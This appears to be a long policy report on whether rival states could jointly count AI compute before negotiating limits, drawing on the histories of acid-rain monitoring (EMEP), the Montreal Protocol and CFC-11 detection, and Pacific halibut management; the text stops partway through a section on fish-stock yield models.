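# Joint scientific monitoring bodies before international limits on AI compute

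## What is a joint scientific monitoring body, and what would it measure in AI?

A joint scientific monitoring body is a group of experts from several states, often rival ones, who measure a resource or an activity by agreed methods and report the results to all the states. Governments have used such bodies to monitor air pollution, fish and whale stocks, and nuclear explosions. In several of these fields, a binding limit (a ceiling that states must keep under a treaty in force) came alongside the measurements or after them.

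The proposal for artificial intelligence (AI) follows that order. The monitoring body would measure compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Rival states would first agree to count it together, using one set of rules and one shared set of figures. They would decide afterwards whether to limit it, and at what level.

### Monitoring, verification and assessment

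Monitoring is easy to confuse with verification and scientific assessment. Monitoring means measuring how much of something exists or happens, whether or not any rule limits it. Verification means checking whether a party follows a rule it has accepted. A scientific assessment reviews existing research for governments, without making new measurements.

A data centre is a building that houses thousands of computer chips. An inspector who counts them is doing monitoring, and her count is just as useful without a treaty. If the government has signed a ban on training AI systems above a certain size, and she checks that no such training took place, she is doing verification. This is considerably harder because she needs evidence of what the chips were doing over the past months. An expert who summarises published papers on AI risk for ministers is doing assessment, which does not require visiting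 the data centre. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 is an assessment, and 33 countries contributed to it (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

Writers on AI often use "verification" more loosely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things that could be verified. By that definition, a chip count alone is verification. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing the order of monitoring and limits, because a state can agree to a count without agreeing to any rule.

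AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, separates monitoring from inspection in its design for a new AI organisation. A standing monitoring network would draw on power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns of cloud use and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would make routine on-site visits to the largest facilities, and could also inspect sites when a state requests it or when the network's data show an anomaly.

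### Chips, FLOP and FLOP/s

An AI chip is a specialised processor that performs a great many simple calculations at once. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", using the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, as a yardstick. Developers need many chips working together. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe systems of tens of thousands of chips, joined by fast networking, in data centres that can cover several football fields. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. The treaty draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) describes the very largest AI data centres as those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

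A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures the speed of a chip or data centre, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed.

Someone who knows only the size of a computation cannot tell how large a cluster performed it. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Sastry and colleagues assume a utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved in practice) of 30%. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 would need about 39 days.

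How the chips are used also matters. Training is one enormous computation in which a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less compute per answer, but a popular model produces a very large number of answers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single running copy uses perhaps a few dozen chips. They also cite Google's estimate that inference accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning in 2019–2021, and an Amazon estimate of 90% for its own cloud workload. Those shares are old, and today's may be quite different. But the same chips can still often do either job, so a monitoring body could not tell from a chip count alone which one they were doing.

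A joint body might report two quantities, a stock and a flow. The stock is the number of chips installed at a given date, or their combined speed in FLOP/s. The flow is the number of operations the chips perform over a period, in FLOP. Public estimates of the stock already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The flow is harder for an outsider to estimate, because it depends on how heavily the owners used their chips.

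The stock of computing capacity limits the flow of operations, since no cluster can perform more operations than its peak speed multiplied by the time available. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both measures. It required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

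### Why count compute and not something else

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute, and governments ultimately care about what AI systems can do, not how many chips they run on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, still argues for measuring compute, partly because present techniques for looking inside an AI model are too weak to prove much about it to another party. The Board thinks outsiders could verify the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, now or in the near future.

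The Board first argues that compute is necessary. Training frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, takes huge amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is also detectable, because it takes up buildings and draws power, and quantifiable, because chips have a known speed and memory. It is excludable because the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Few firms make the hardware. According to the Board, one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A monitoring body could therefore count chips at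 the factories as well as in data centres.

The other ingredients do worse on most of these tests. Sastry and colleagues rate data and algorithms low on detectability and talent low on quantifiability, while they rate compute high on everything they compare. They include several OpenAI employees, and they concede that focusing on deep learning, a branch of AI that uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases their analysis towards finding compute important.

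The argument that AI developers need large amounts of compute is the most open to attack. It holds for building the largest general models but not for some dangerous uses. Researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which anyone could download, with $200 and one chip. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised biological models might help to identify new pathogens using very little compute. Algorithms also improve, so each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. A compute total is therefore a fair indication of who could build the next frontier model, but a rough measure of danger that becomes less accurate over time.

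Small facilities are another weakness, because they are much harder to find than large ones. This probably matters less for monitoring than for verification. Negotiators can still use a world total that misses a few per cent of chips in scattered server rooms, but a ban on some kind of training can fail because of one undetected site large enough to do it.

### How compute differs from fish and air

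Economists call a fish stock in the open sea a common-pool resource because it is difficult to keep people out and what one user takes, another cannot have. The atmosphere is similar when used as a place to put waste. Compute shares only the second trait. Two users cannot run different jobs on the same computing power at the same time, but the owner can exclude anyone by unplugging the machine, so Sastry and colleagues class it as a private good. Factories make it and companies buy it, whereas fish and air spread across borders naturally.

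Scientists have to estimate how many cod are in the sea, but somebody nearly always knows how many chips are in a data centre, because somebody paid for them. Much of the work of a joint chip count would therefore be getting owners to disclose that number and checking that it is true. Countries would also have a different motive for counting. Boats that overfish ruin the fishery for everyone, themselves included, so each fleet has some interest in knowing the state of the stock. One country's chips do not use up another's, and the shared danger, if there is one, lies in what people build with them. Biologists can at least propose a sustainable catch based on how many fish can breed each year. No similar natural quantity marks the point at which there are too many chips, so deriving a ceiling from a chip count would require a separate judgment about risk.

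Governments might buy more chips during the count if they expect a future limit to be based on their current holdings. This would raise their baseline, the measured level from which negotiators calculate cuts or shares.

Uranium is in some ways a closer comparison. Sastry and colleagues compare tracking chips to nuclear accounting, in which national and international authorities record who produces nuclear material, where it goes and how its holders use it. They admit the comparison is loose. A chip carries out a process rather than going through one as uranium does, so it is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. An enrichment plant also makes a narrow range of products, whereas a large AI model can serve almost any purpose.

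### Compute thresholds in domestic law

Legislators have already set compute thresholds above which certain rules apply. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a finished model). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and counts compute the same way.

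None of these thresholds limits how much compute a developer may use. A large developer that passes 10²⁶ operations in California must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it may then train a model ten times bigger. The thresholds also don't depend on an outside body measuring compute. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to record their own "computing assumptions" in a memorandum on whether the law covers them.

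These laws all apply to the operations that go into one model, but the United States is preparing an export rule based on the computing capacity of a data centre or network. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch report of November 2026, reports that the rule is expected to apply when a foreign data centre or network has more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 750 H100s.

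Nothing comparable exists internationally. As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits compute. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described the international proposals as being at a "conceptual or early negotiation stage". Among those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest training thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A France-led declaration in November promises shared information and early warning of serious incidents. Canada, Japan and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding.

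### Before, together or after

States can measure AI compute for some years before they plan any limit on it. If they later negotiate one, they start from a baseline that all of them helped produce. The disadvantages are that any limit comes later and that each state reveals something about its strength before the others have promised anything in return.

One treaty can also set both the limit on compute and the way to measure it. This saves time, but the answer to every technical question then helps some states at the expense of others. If older chips count for less, for example, a state with many of them can keep more computing power under the limit, and its experts will know that when they argue about how to count them.

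Alternatively, governments could agree on the limit first. Several designs for AI treaties work roughly this way. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten analyse, most existing chips come under control through declarations that states make when they join. Governments would set the limit using their own estimates of what the others hold, and learn afterwards how accurate those estimates were.

Even if scientists started work long before any limits took effect, governments would still have to make a judgment that measurements alone cannot settle, about how much doubt over compliance to accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. War on the Rocks treats both numbers as political judgments about how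 much doubt each government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

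## How did joint measurement lead to limits on air pollution and ozone-depleting chemicals?

European governments measured acid rain together for thirteen years before they signed a binding agreement to cut the emissions that cause it. They took another nine years to agree on cuts calculated from the measurements. Governments moved faster on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They agreed on a limit while scientists were still unsure about the damage, and tightened it as the evidence improved.

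### The OECD study and EMEP

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls with rain and snow, often in another country. Tørseth (2012), in *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*, traces the discovery of this problem to a network of stations that had measured the nutrients reaching European farmland since 1947. Swedish scientists noticed that the rain was gradually becoming more acidic. In 1968 Svante Odén proposed that sulphur from human activity could harm ecosystems far from its source.

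The claim was contentious, because it meant that one country's factories were damaging another country's lakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries, coordinated a measurement programme from 1972 to 1977 to test it. NILU, the Norwegian air research institute that compiled the results, describes the final report as a breakthrough. The report showed that pollution travelled long distances and that a country could do very little about its acid rain through national measures alone. The results also showed that Western Europe could not solve the problem without the East.

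The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme, or EMEP, extended the work to countries on both sides of the Cold War. IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute, credits the OECD study and a Swedish report for the UN's 1972 Stockholm conference with preparing the way for EMEP. The programme's steering body first met on 31 August 1977 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which had members in both blocs. The steering body's chairman was Dutch, and its four vice-chairmen came from Hungary, Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom.

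*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) gives the fullest account of EMEP's early years. The collection is informative about how the programme ran, but its nearly 60 contributors took part in the work and had an obvious interest in calling it a success. Each country ran and paid for its own stations. A centre at NILU coordinated the chemical measurements, and modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow calculated where the pollution went.

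The early reports were poor, mostly because national laboratories sent their data late or incomplete. Their results became properly comparable only after "round-robin" exercises, in which laboratories run the same test and compare their answers. Experts from NILU visited stations to check how the staff worked, but Eastern bloc governments were at first reluctant to let them in. American export restrictions blocked a better computer that the Moscow centre needed, until diplomats negotiated a solution.

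### The source-receptor matrix

Negotiators wanted to know whose sulphur was falling on whom. EMEP's modellers answered with a table, the source-receptor matrix, that linked every country's emissions to every country's acid rain. They combined emissions data with weather records in a computer model and calculated what share of each country's sulphur came down in each other country. If E(i) is the amount that country i emits, and a(ij) is the fraction of it that falls in country j, the total deposition in country j is:

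D(j) = Σᵢ a(ij) × E(i)

In an invented example, country A emits 100 units of sulphur and country B emits 50. Sixty percent of A's emissions fall within A and 30% fall in B. Fifty percent of B's emissions fall within B and 10% fall in A. The rest falls in the sea or in other countries.

| | Falls in A | Falls in B | Falls elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (emits 100) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| From B (emits 50) | 5 | 25 | 20 |
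| Total received | 65 | 55 | |

The table shows both governments that 30 of B's 55 units of sulphur come from A and 25 from B itself, so A can no longer deny that its sulphur reaches B, and B can no longer blame A for all of it.

Suppose B wants to bring its deposition down to 40. It could do this alone by cutting its emissions from 50 to 20, because half of what it emits falls at home. A could achieve the same result for B by cutting its emissions from 100 to 50. B's cut is smaller, at 30 units rather than 50, so it is cheaper if a unit costs the same to remove in both countries. A's cut is cheaper only if removing a unit there costs less than three-fifths of what it costs in B. But A's cut would also lower A's own deposition from 65 to 35, whereas B's cut would lower it only to 62. The two governments can use these figures to discuss how to share the work and whether one should pay the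 other, though the figures don't determine who ought to pay.

Some countries cannot solve the problem alone. If B's lakes could tolerate only 25 units, B could close all its power stations and still receive 30 units from A.

Norway was in this position. According to the EMEP table for 2000 that Sliggers and Kakebeeke reproduce, about 74,300 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway that year. Norwegian sources accounted for 3,700 tonnes, or 5%, and British sources for 13,300. The United Kingdom received about 191,700 tonnes, roughly two-thirds of it from British sources. Only about 2% of British emissions landed in Norway, so a British cut of 100 tonnes would have reduced the sulphur falling on Norway by about two tonnes.

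Stations can measure how much sulphur falls in a place but not which country it came from, so the fractions in the matrix come from a model. Many governments had reservations about the model at first, and the modellers' name for the tables, "blame matrices", probably added to them. Governments accepted the tables after much discussion and explanation.

### A convention without a limit

In 1976, the Soviet Union proposed a series of high-level European conferences, including one on the environment. Western governments suspected the proposal was propaganda. Norway and Sweden, which wanted less acid rain, needed the Soviet Union's support, and the Soviet government needed a subject for its conference. The Soviet government also estimated that acid rain was costing the country's agriculture more than $150 million a year.

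Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who later chaired the convention's governing body, recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's collection that the British delegation openly doubted whether acid rain crossed borders. The Norwegians and Swedes replied with data showing that several times more sulphur fell on their countries than they emitted. At the end of 1978 EMEP's first results supported them and, as Sokolovsky tells it, left the British cornered. West Germany and France then argued that too few countries cared about acid rain to justify a convention. EMEP's measurements had answered the scientific objection, but they could not show that the problem was urgent enough to act on.

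Governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution on 13 November 1979. In the treaty text, reprinted in UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015), the parties promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and "as far as possible, gradually reduce" it, but set no figure or date. Their commitments to exchange information were more precise, and they stressed the need to carry out EMEP, the joint monitoring programme, in full. Stations stayed under the jurisdiction of their host country, and modellers had to disclose their methods for regular review.

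The model worked best with emissions data for each square of a grid of Europe. The Soviet government refused to supply these data because they would have shown where its industry was. Article 8 of the convention therefore let countries report either emissions by grid square or fluxes, the amounts of pollution crossing their borders. Soviet specialists planned to calculate the fluxes for each 150-kilometre stretch of the western border, at intervals of six hours or less, and send them to Oslo. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met there and concluded that they could compare the results of the two modelling centres.

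This kept the Soviet Union in the programme, but its neighbours had to rely on Moscow's calculations for a large part of the continent. They could examine the method but not the detailed emissions data used in it. The Moscow centre calculated fluxes for the Soviet Union and its allies until 1991.

### Paying for EMEP, then cutting by 30%

The first binding protocol to the convention funded the measurements. The UN Environment Programme had paid for part of EMEP's international work, but its money was due to run out at the end of 1984, and voluntary contributions had fallen short. The protocol of 28 September 1984 required European members to contribute on a scale based on their UN dues, while Canada and the United States paid voluntarily. Twenty years later, the compulsory contributions for the international centres came to only about $2.1 million a year, including $488,000 from Germany,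 not counting the cost of national stations.

Governments signed the first limit in Helsinki in July 1985. It required each party to cut its annual sulphur emissions, or the amount of sulphur crossing its borders, by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. Participants disagree about whether 19 or 21 countries signed. The United Kingdom, the United States, Poland and Czechoslovakia, all large emitters, did not join.

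Norway, Sweden and Finland had proposed a 30% cut in sulphur emissions in 1983, mainly to start a negotiation. West Germany had meanwhile changed sides. From 1982 its press carried many reports of dying forests, and the government began to push for cuts. At a conference in Munich in June 1984, officials spent one afternoon and evening on what the German delegate Dieter Jost calls a very simple calculation. Equipment that removes sulphur from chimney gases catches 80 to 95% of it, so fitting the equipment to all power stations would lower most countries' total emissions by about 30%.

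So the target was based on how far engineers could reduce emissions from chimneys. EMEP had shown that sulphur crossed borders, but nobody had used its matrix to work out how much each country should cut. The American and British governments objected that the target had no scientific justification. Lars Björkbom, a Swede who later chaired the convention's strategy group and had good reason to favour the protocol, concedes that they were right.

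Under a flat percentage cut, a tonne of sulphur counts the same whichever country emits it and wherever it falls. In the invented case, if both A and B cut by 30%, B would receive 38.5 units, slightly less than its target of 40. The two countries would together have cut emissions by 45 units, when a 30-unit cut by B alone would have met the target.

But a flat cut was easy to negotiate and check. Each country reported its emissions every year and explained how it had calculated them, and EMEP calculated how much sulphur crossed borders. By 1993 every party had met its target, and together they had cut emissions by more than half. Many would have met their targets anyway. Soviet planners, for example, had already expected a cut of at least 43% in the European part of the country.

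### Critical loads and the RAINS model

The parties knew that a second flat cut would be expensive and, in many places, pointless, because thin Scandinavian soils are damaged by amounts of acid that soils elsewhere can absorb. The 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides therefore introduced the critical load, an estimate, "according to present knowledge", of how much pollution a sensitive part of the environment can receive without significant harm.

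A centre in the Netherlands drew up maps of critical loads across Europe. By 1991, 14 countries had appointed national centres to supply their own figures. For the other countries, the mapmakers used general data on soils, forests and weather. They now had an estimate of how much pollution each area could tolerate, and EMEP could show how much it received and from which countries.

The remaining question was what it would cost to bring the two closer together. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, where Eastern and Western scientists worked together, had begun building a model called RAINS in 1983. For each country it contained a cost curve, showing how much the country would have to spend to reach each lower level of emissions. The modellers then looked for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would bring deposition down to a chosen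 target everywhere. If C(i) is country i's cost of reducing its emissions to E(i), and T(j) is the target for area j, the calculation is:

minimise Σᵢ C(i), provided that Σᵢ a(ij) × E(i) ≤ T(j) for every area j

The source-receptor matrix supplies the a(ij) terms, which the modellers needed to calculate the lowest cost of protecting a given lake. Without the matrix, they could have calculated only the lowest cost of cutting Europe's total emissions.

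Agreeing on targets was harder than the mathematics. Early model runs showed that no feasible set of cuts would bring every area below its critical load. Governments then tried choosing targets for their own territory, but some submitted none, and an ambitious target in one country could force expensive cuts on its neighbours, so the negotiators abandoned this approach. The Norwegian delegation suggested reducing the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere, and the negotiators settled on 60%. If country B in the example has a critical load of 30 and receives 55, its excess is 25. Cutting that excess by 60%, or 15, gives a target of 40.

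Percentage targets had come back, but they now applied to damage instead of emissions, so each country's cut could be different. Negotiators took one RAINS scenario as the starting point for the final bargaining over the protocol, which they signed in Oslo on 14 June 1994. The modellers later estimated that this approach saved several billion euros a year compared with a flat cut giving the same protection. They were assessing their own work, but some saving was to be expected.

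They also admit that only a few experts understand RAINS in detail, so most negotiators have to trust somebody else's account of it, and that the habit of working by consensus can keep dissenting scientists out. During the Oslo negotiations, governments received results from RAINS and two other models, partly as a check. When the modellers compared the results afterwards, they found that the differences came mainly from the input data and only partly from the methods, so agreeing on the data had mattered more than choosing the right model.

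AI negotiators could copy the shared data and the independent modelling centres, but they would have no critical load to aim for.

Canada and the United States had already gone from joint study to joint limits in the Great Lakes. A 1909 treaty between them had created the International Joint Commission, with three members from each country. In 1964 the two governments asked it to investigate pollution in Lake Erie, Lake Ontario and part of the St Lawrence River. Its scientists identified phosphorus, largely from sewage and detergents, as the main cause of excessive algae in the lakes, and the commission's 1970 report recommended reducing phosphorus. The Great Lakes Water Quality Agreement of April 1972 set common water-quality objectives and limits on phosphorus, and made the commission responsible for tracking progress. This was quick by European standards, but only two governments were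 involved, and they already had a commission they both trusted.

### Ozone: a limit before the evidence was complete

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

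The UN Environment Programme set up a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer in 1977. It brought together experts from governments, international agencies and other organisations to compare research and publish regular reviews. National agencies and research institutes made the measurements, so the committee assessed research more than it monitored the ozone layer.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and observation and to exchange data, but did not limit any chemical. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. At Halley Bay, where the Survey had measured ozone since the 1950s, springtime levels had fallen to about two-thirds of their level in earlier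 decades. None of the models had predicted this. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as possible errors. NASA scientists later confirmed the ozone hole from the same data.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they knew that CFCs were building up in the atmosphere and would stay there for decades, that chlorine destroys ozone, and that an ozone hole was opening over Antarctica every spring. They did not know that CFCs were causing the hole, which some scientists blamed on changes in atmospheric circulation or the solar cycle. No one had firmly established a loss of ozone over the rest of the world. The US National Academy of Sciences had also lowered its forecast of the eventual loss from continued CFC use, from about 16% in 1979 to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Richard Benedick, who led the American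 delegation, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators acted on theory, without measurable evidence of damage.

Two weeks after the signing, scientists who had flown research aircraft into the ozone hole announced results that pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that ozone had also declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere, by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986. Governments had already agreed on a modest limit that they could revise, although waiting a year would have given them a much stronger case.

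### Counting consumption and changing the limit

The Montreal Protocol first froze consumption of the five main CFCs at the 1986 level, then required a 20% cut and, from mid-1998, a 50% cut. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply. Separate limits applied to production.

Nobody could have measured the gas leaking from every refrigerator, so the negotiators defined consumption in a way that officials could calculate from factory and customs records:

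consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes of a CFC, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90 tonnes. Under a 50% cut, it may consume 45. The parties also weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11, which has a weight of 1. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80. The same calculation would work for AI chips, with computing speed as the weight.

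Governments had to report their 1986 figures within three months of joining, so some promised percentage cuts before telling the others what their baselines were. Because 1986 had already ended, raising consumption after the signing could not give them a higher baseline. The one exception, which the Soviet Union wanted, allowed a country with CFC plants already under construction and written into its national plans to add their output to its 1986 figure, within limits.

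The parties must review the controls at least every four years, and they convene panels of experts before each review. One panel assesses the science of the ozone layer, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the available substitutes and their costs. To cut a listed chemical faster, the parties can adopt an adjustment. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a qualified majority can adopt it. The adjustment binds every party about six months after official notice, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

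In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. Developing countries had until 2010. In five years the parties had gone from agreeing to halve CFC use to agreeing to end it, without having to negotiate a new treaty for the chemicals already on the list.

### What the air revealed about CFC-11

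Consumption figures come from governments, and a government can only report the production it knows about and is willing to admit. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average, so if all emissions stopped, the amount in the air would fall by roughly 2% a year. Scientists can measure how fast it is actually falling and calculate current emissions from the difference.

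Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and equipment leak the gas for decades, but those emissions should have been shrinking. They calculated that emissions had instead risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again, most likely in eastern Asia.

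A global average could not show where the rise in CFC-11 emissions came from. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, which used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that receive air from the Chinese mainland. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and that the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

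The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and enforcement. Montzka and another group of colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen to about their 2008–2012 level by 2019. The stations that detected the violation belonged to national agencies and research networks, which had kept measuring CFC-11 long after governments declared that production had ended.

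## Why did counting fish and whales often fail to limit the catch?

Scientists who count fish and whales usually get most of their figures from the boats whose catch they may advise governments to cut, whereas the stations that detected the new CFC-11 emissions did not depend on chemical companies for their data. A joint commission on the Pacific coast of North America still managed to measure a shrinking halibut stock, gained the power to limit the catch, and saw the stock recover. But in the Antarctic, governments had a commission and a catch limit for years while whalers killed nearly all the blue whales.

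### The Pacific halibut commission

Canada and the United States began trying to protect their shared fisheries in 1892. An earlier joint commission proposed rules that Canada adopted in full in 1910, but the United States did not adopt matching rules because Washington State interests opposed them. A 1919 draft treaty also failed because it included clauses on tariffs and port rights. In *Agreements, Conventions and Treaties Between Canada and the United States of America*, a history that the halibut commission itself published, Bell (1969) argues that the 1923 treaty succeeded because it left trade out.

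The *1923 Convention for the Preservation of the Halibut Fishery* set up a commission whose main task was research. Each government appointed two of the commission's four members, who were to investigate the life history of the halibut and recommend regulations. The convention's only restriction on fishing was a three-month winter closure, which the industry wanted mainly to support prices.

The commission's staff, led by the biologist William Thompson, gauged how many fish were in the sea by the catch per "skate", a standard length of line carrying baited hooks. If the same line catches fewer fish each year, there are probably fewer fish to catch. Captains gave the staff their logbooks, some of which went back to 1906. The staff also released thousands of tagged halibut, paid fishermen for returning the tags, and followed drifting eggs with fine silk nets.

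*Report of the International Fisheries Commission* (Babcock, Found and colleagues, 1931), a reprint of the commissioners' 1928 report to both governments, reports that the catch on the oldest grounds fell from nearly 300 pounds per skate of gear in 1906 to below 50 pounds in 1926. The total catch did not reveal this decline, since it still exceeded 50 million pounds a year. Boats had kept the total up by setting more lines and moving north and west, until they needed 1,800 miles of coast to catch what they had once caught along 600.

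The winter closure had not helped the stock, so the commissioners asked for the power to limit the catch in each area, close nursery grounds and license boats. Washington State interests resisted again. A new treaty, signed in 1930, gave the commission these powers, but the Governor General of Canada and the US President had to approve all regulations, and each government enforced them itself. The first catch limits came in 1932, eight years after the research treaty took effect.

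The halibut commission's staff had to guess when the fleet would reach the limit and announce the closing date 12 to 18 days ahead. Between 1932 and 1976, the catch off British Columbia and southeast Alaska exceeded the limit in 78% of years, though by more than a tenth in only 29%, according to *A hundred years of Pacific halibut management* (2024), the commission's centennial review. The stock still grew, and the yearly catch rose from between 40 and 50 million pounds in 1930 (the commission's publications differ) to over 70 million in the early 1960s.

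### Did the limits save the halibut?

For decades biologists cited the halibut as one of the few overfished stocks that had been successfully rebuilt. Martin Burkenroad, an American biologist, was the main dissenter. From 1948 he argued that natural changes could explain much of the decline, and that the recovery was too fast for the limits to have caused it.

For *Revised Estimates of Halibut Abundance and the Thompson-Burkenroad Debate* (1975), Skud went back to the original logbooks and found mistakes in Thompson's analysis, though as the commission's director he had little to gain from finding fault. Early crews had fished from small boats called dories, with a hook every nine feet. Later crews fished from larger vessels and spaced their hooks thirteen feet apart, so a skate, the standard length of line, carried about 138 hooks instead of 200. Thompson's team had treated the two as equal.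 They had also mixed winter catches, when halibut are easier to catch, with summer ones. Both mistakes made the early stock look larger than it was. In the Gulf of Alaska, Thompson's figures showed the catch per skate falling by 76% between 1915 and 1930, but Skud's corrections reduced that decline to 64%.

That is still a collapse, and Skud thought fishing was probably its major cause. He was more doubtful about the recovery. Crews set far fewer lines after 1930, but half the reduction in the southern area, and three-quarters in the Gulf, came in 1931, before the limits existed. The Depression had made fishing less profitable. Halibut also take at least four years to grow large enough to catch, so limits introduced in 1932 could not have produced the improvement the commission was celebrating by 1934. The fish had also started growing faster, which raises the catch in pounds without increasing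 the number of fish.

In the standard example of science rescuing a fishery, the recovery began with an economic slump, though the limits may well have helped to sustain the stock afterwards. The commission's staff were slow to admit the slump's role, and Skud complained that they had taken criticism as an attack on the commission's integrity.

Canada and the United States also had no control over other countries' fleets. In 1936 the owners of a British factory ship, the Thorland, planned to fish for halibut in the same waters, and only formal protests from both governments stopped them. Foreign trawlers arrived in the 1960s and killed large numbers of young halibut while fishing for other species, as much as 21 million pounds in 1965. The commission had already raised its catch limits, partly because Japan had agreed to stay out only if North American fleets were using the stock fully. By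 1974 the halibut catch had fallen to little more than 20 million pounds. The two countries regained control in 1977, when they extended their fishing jurisdiction to 200 miles from the coast.

### How much can a stock yield?

The halibut commissioners had noticed that a smaller stock can sometimes replace its losses faster. In *Investigations of the International Fisheries Commission to December 1930* (1930), Babcock, Found and colleagues wrote that almost any level of abundance could be stable if boats took no more than the stock was replacing. Biologists express the same idea with the logistic model:

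surplus = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of animals alive, K is the number their environment can support, and r is their yearly growth rate when they are scarce and have plenty of food. The surplus is the number of animals the stock adds in a year, which is also the number that people can kill without shrinking it. The surplus is small when the stock is tiny, because few animals are breeding, and when the stock is close to K, because food is short. It is largest when N is K/2, where it equals rK/4.

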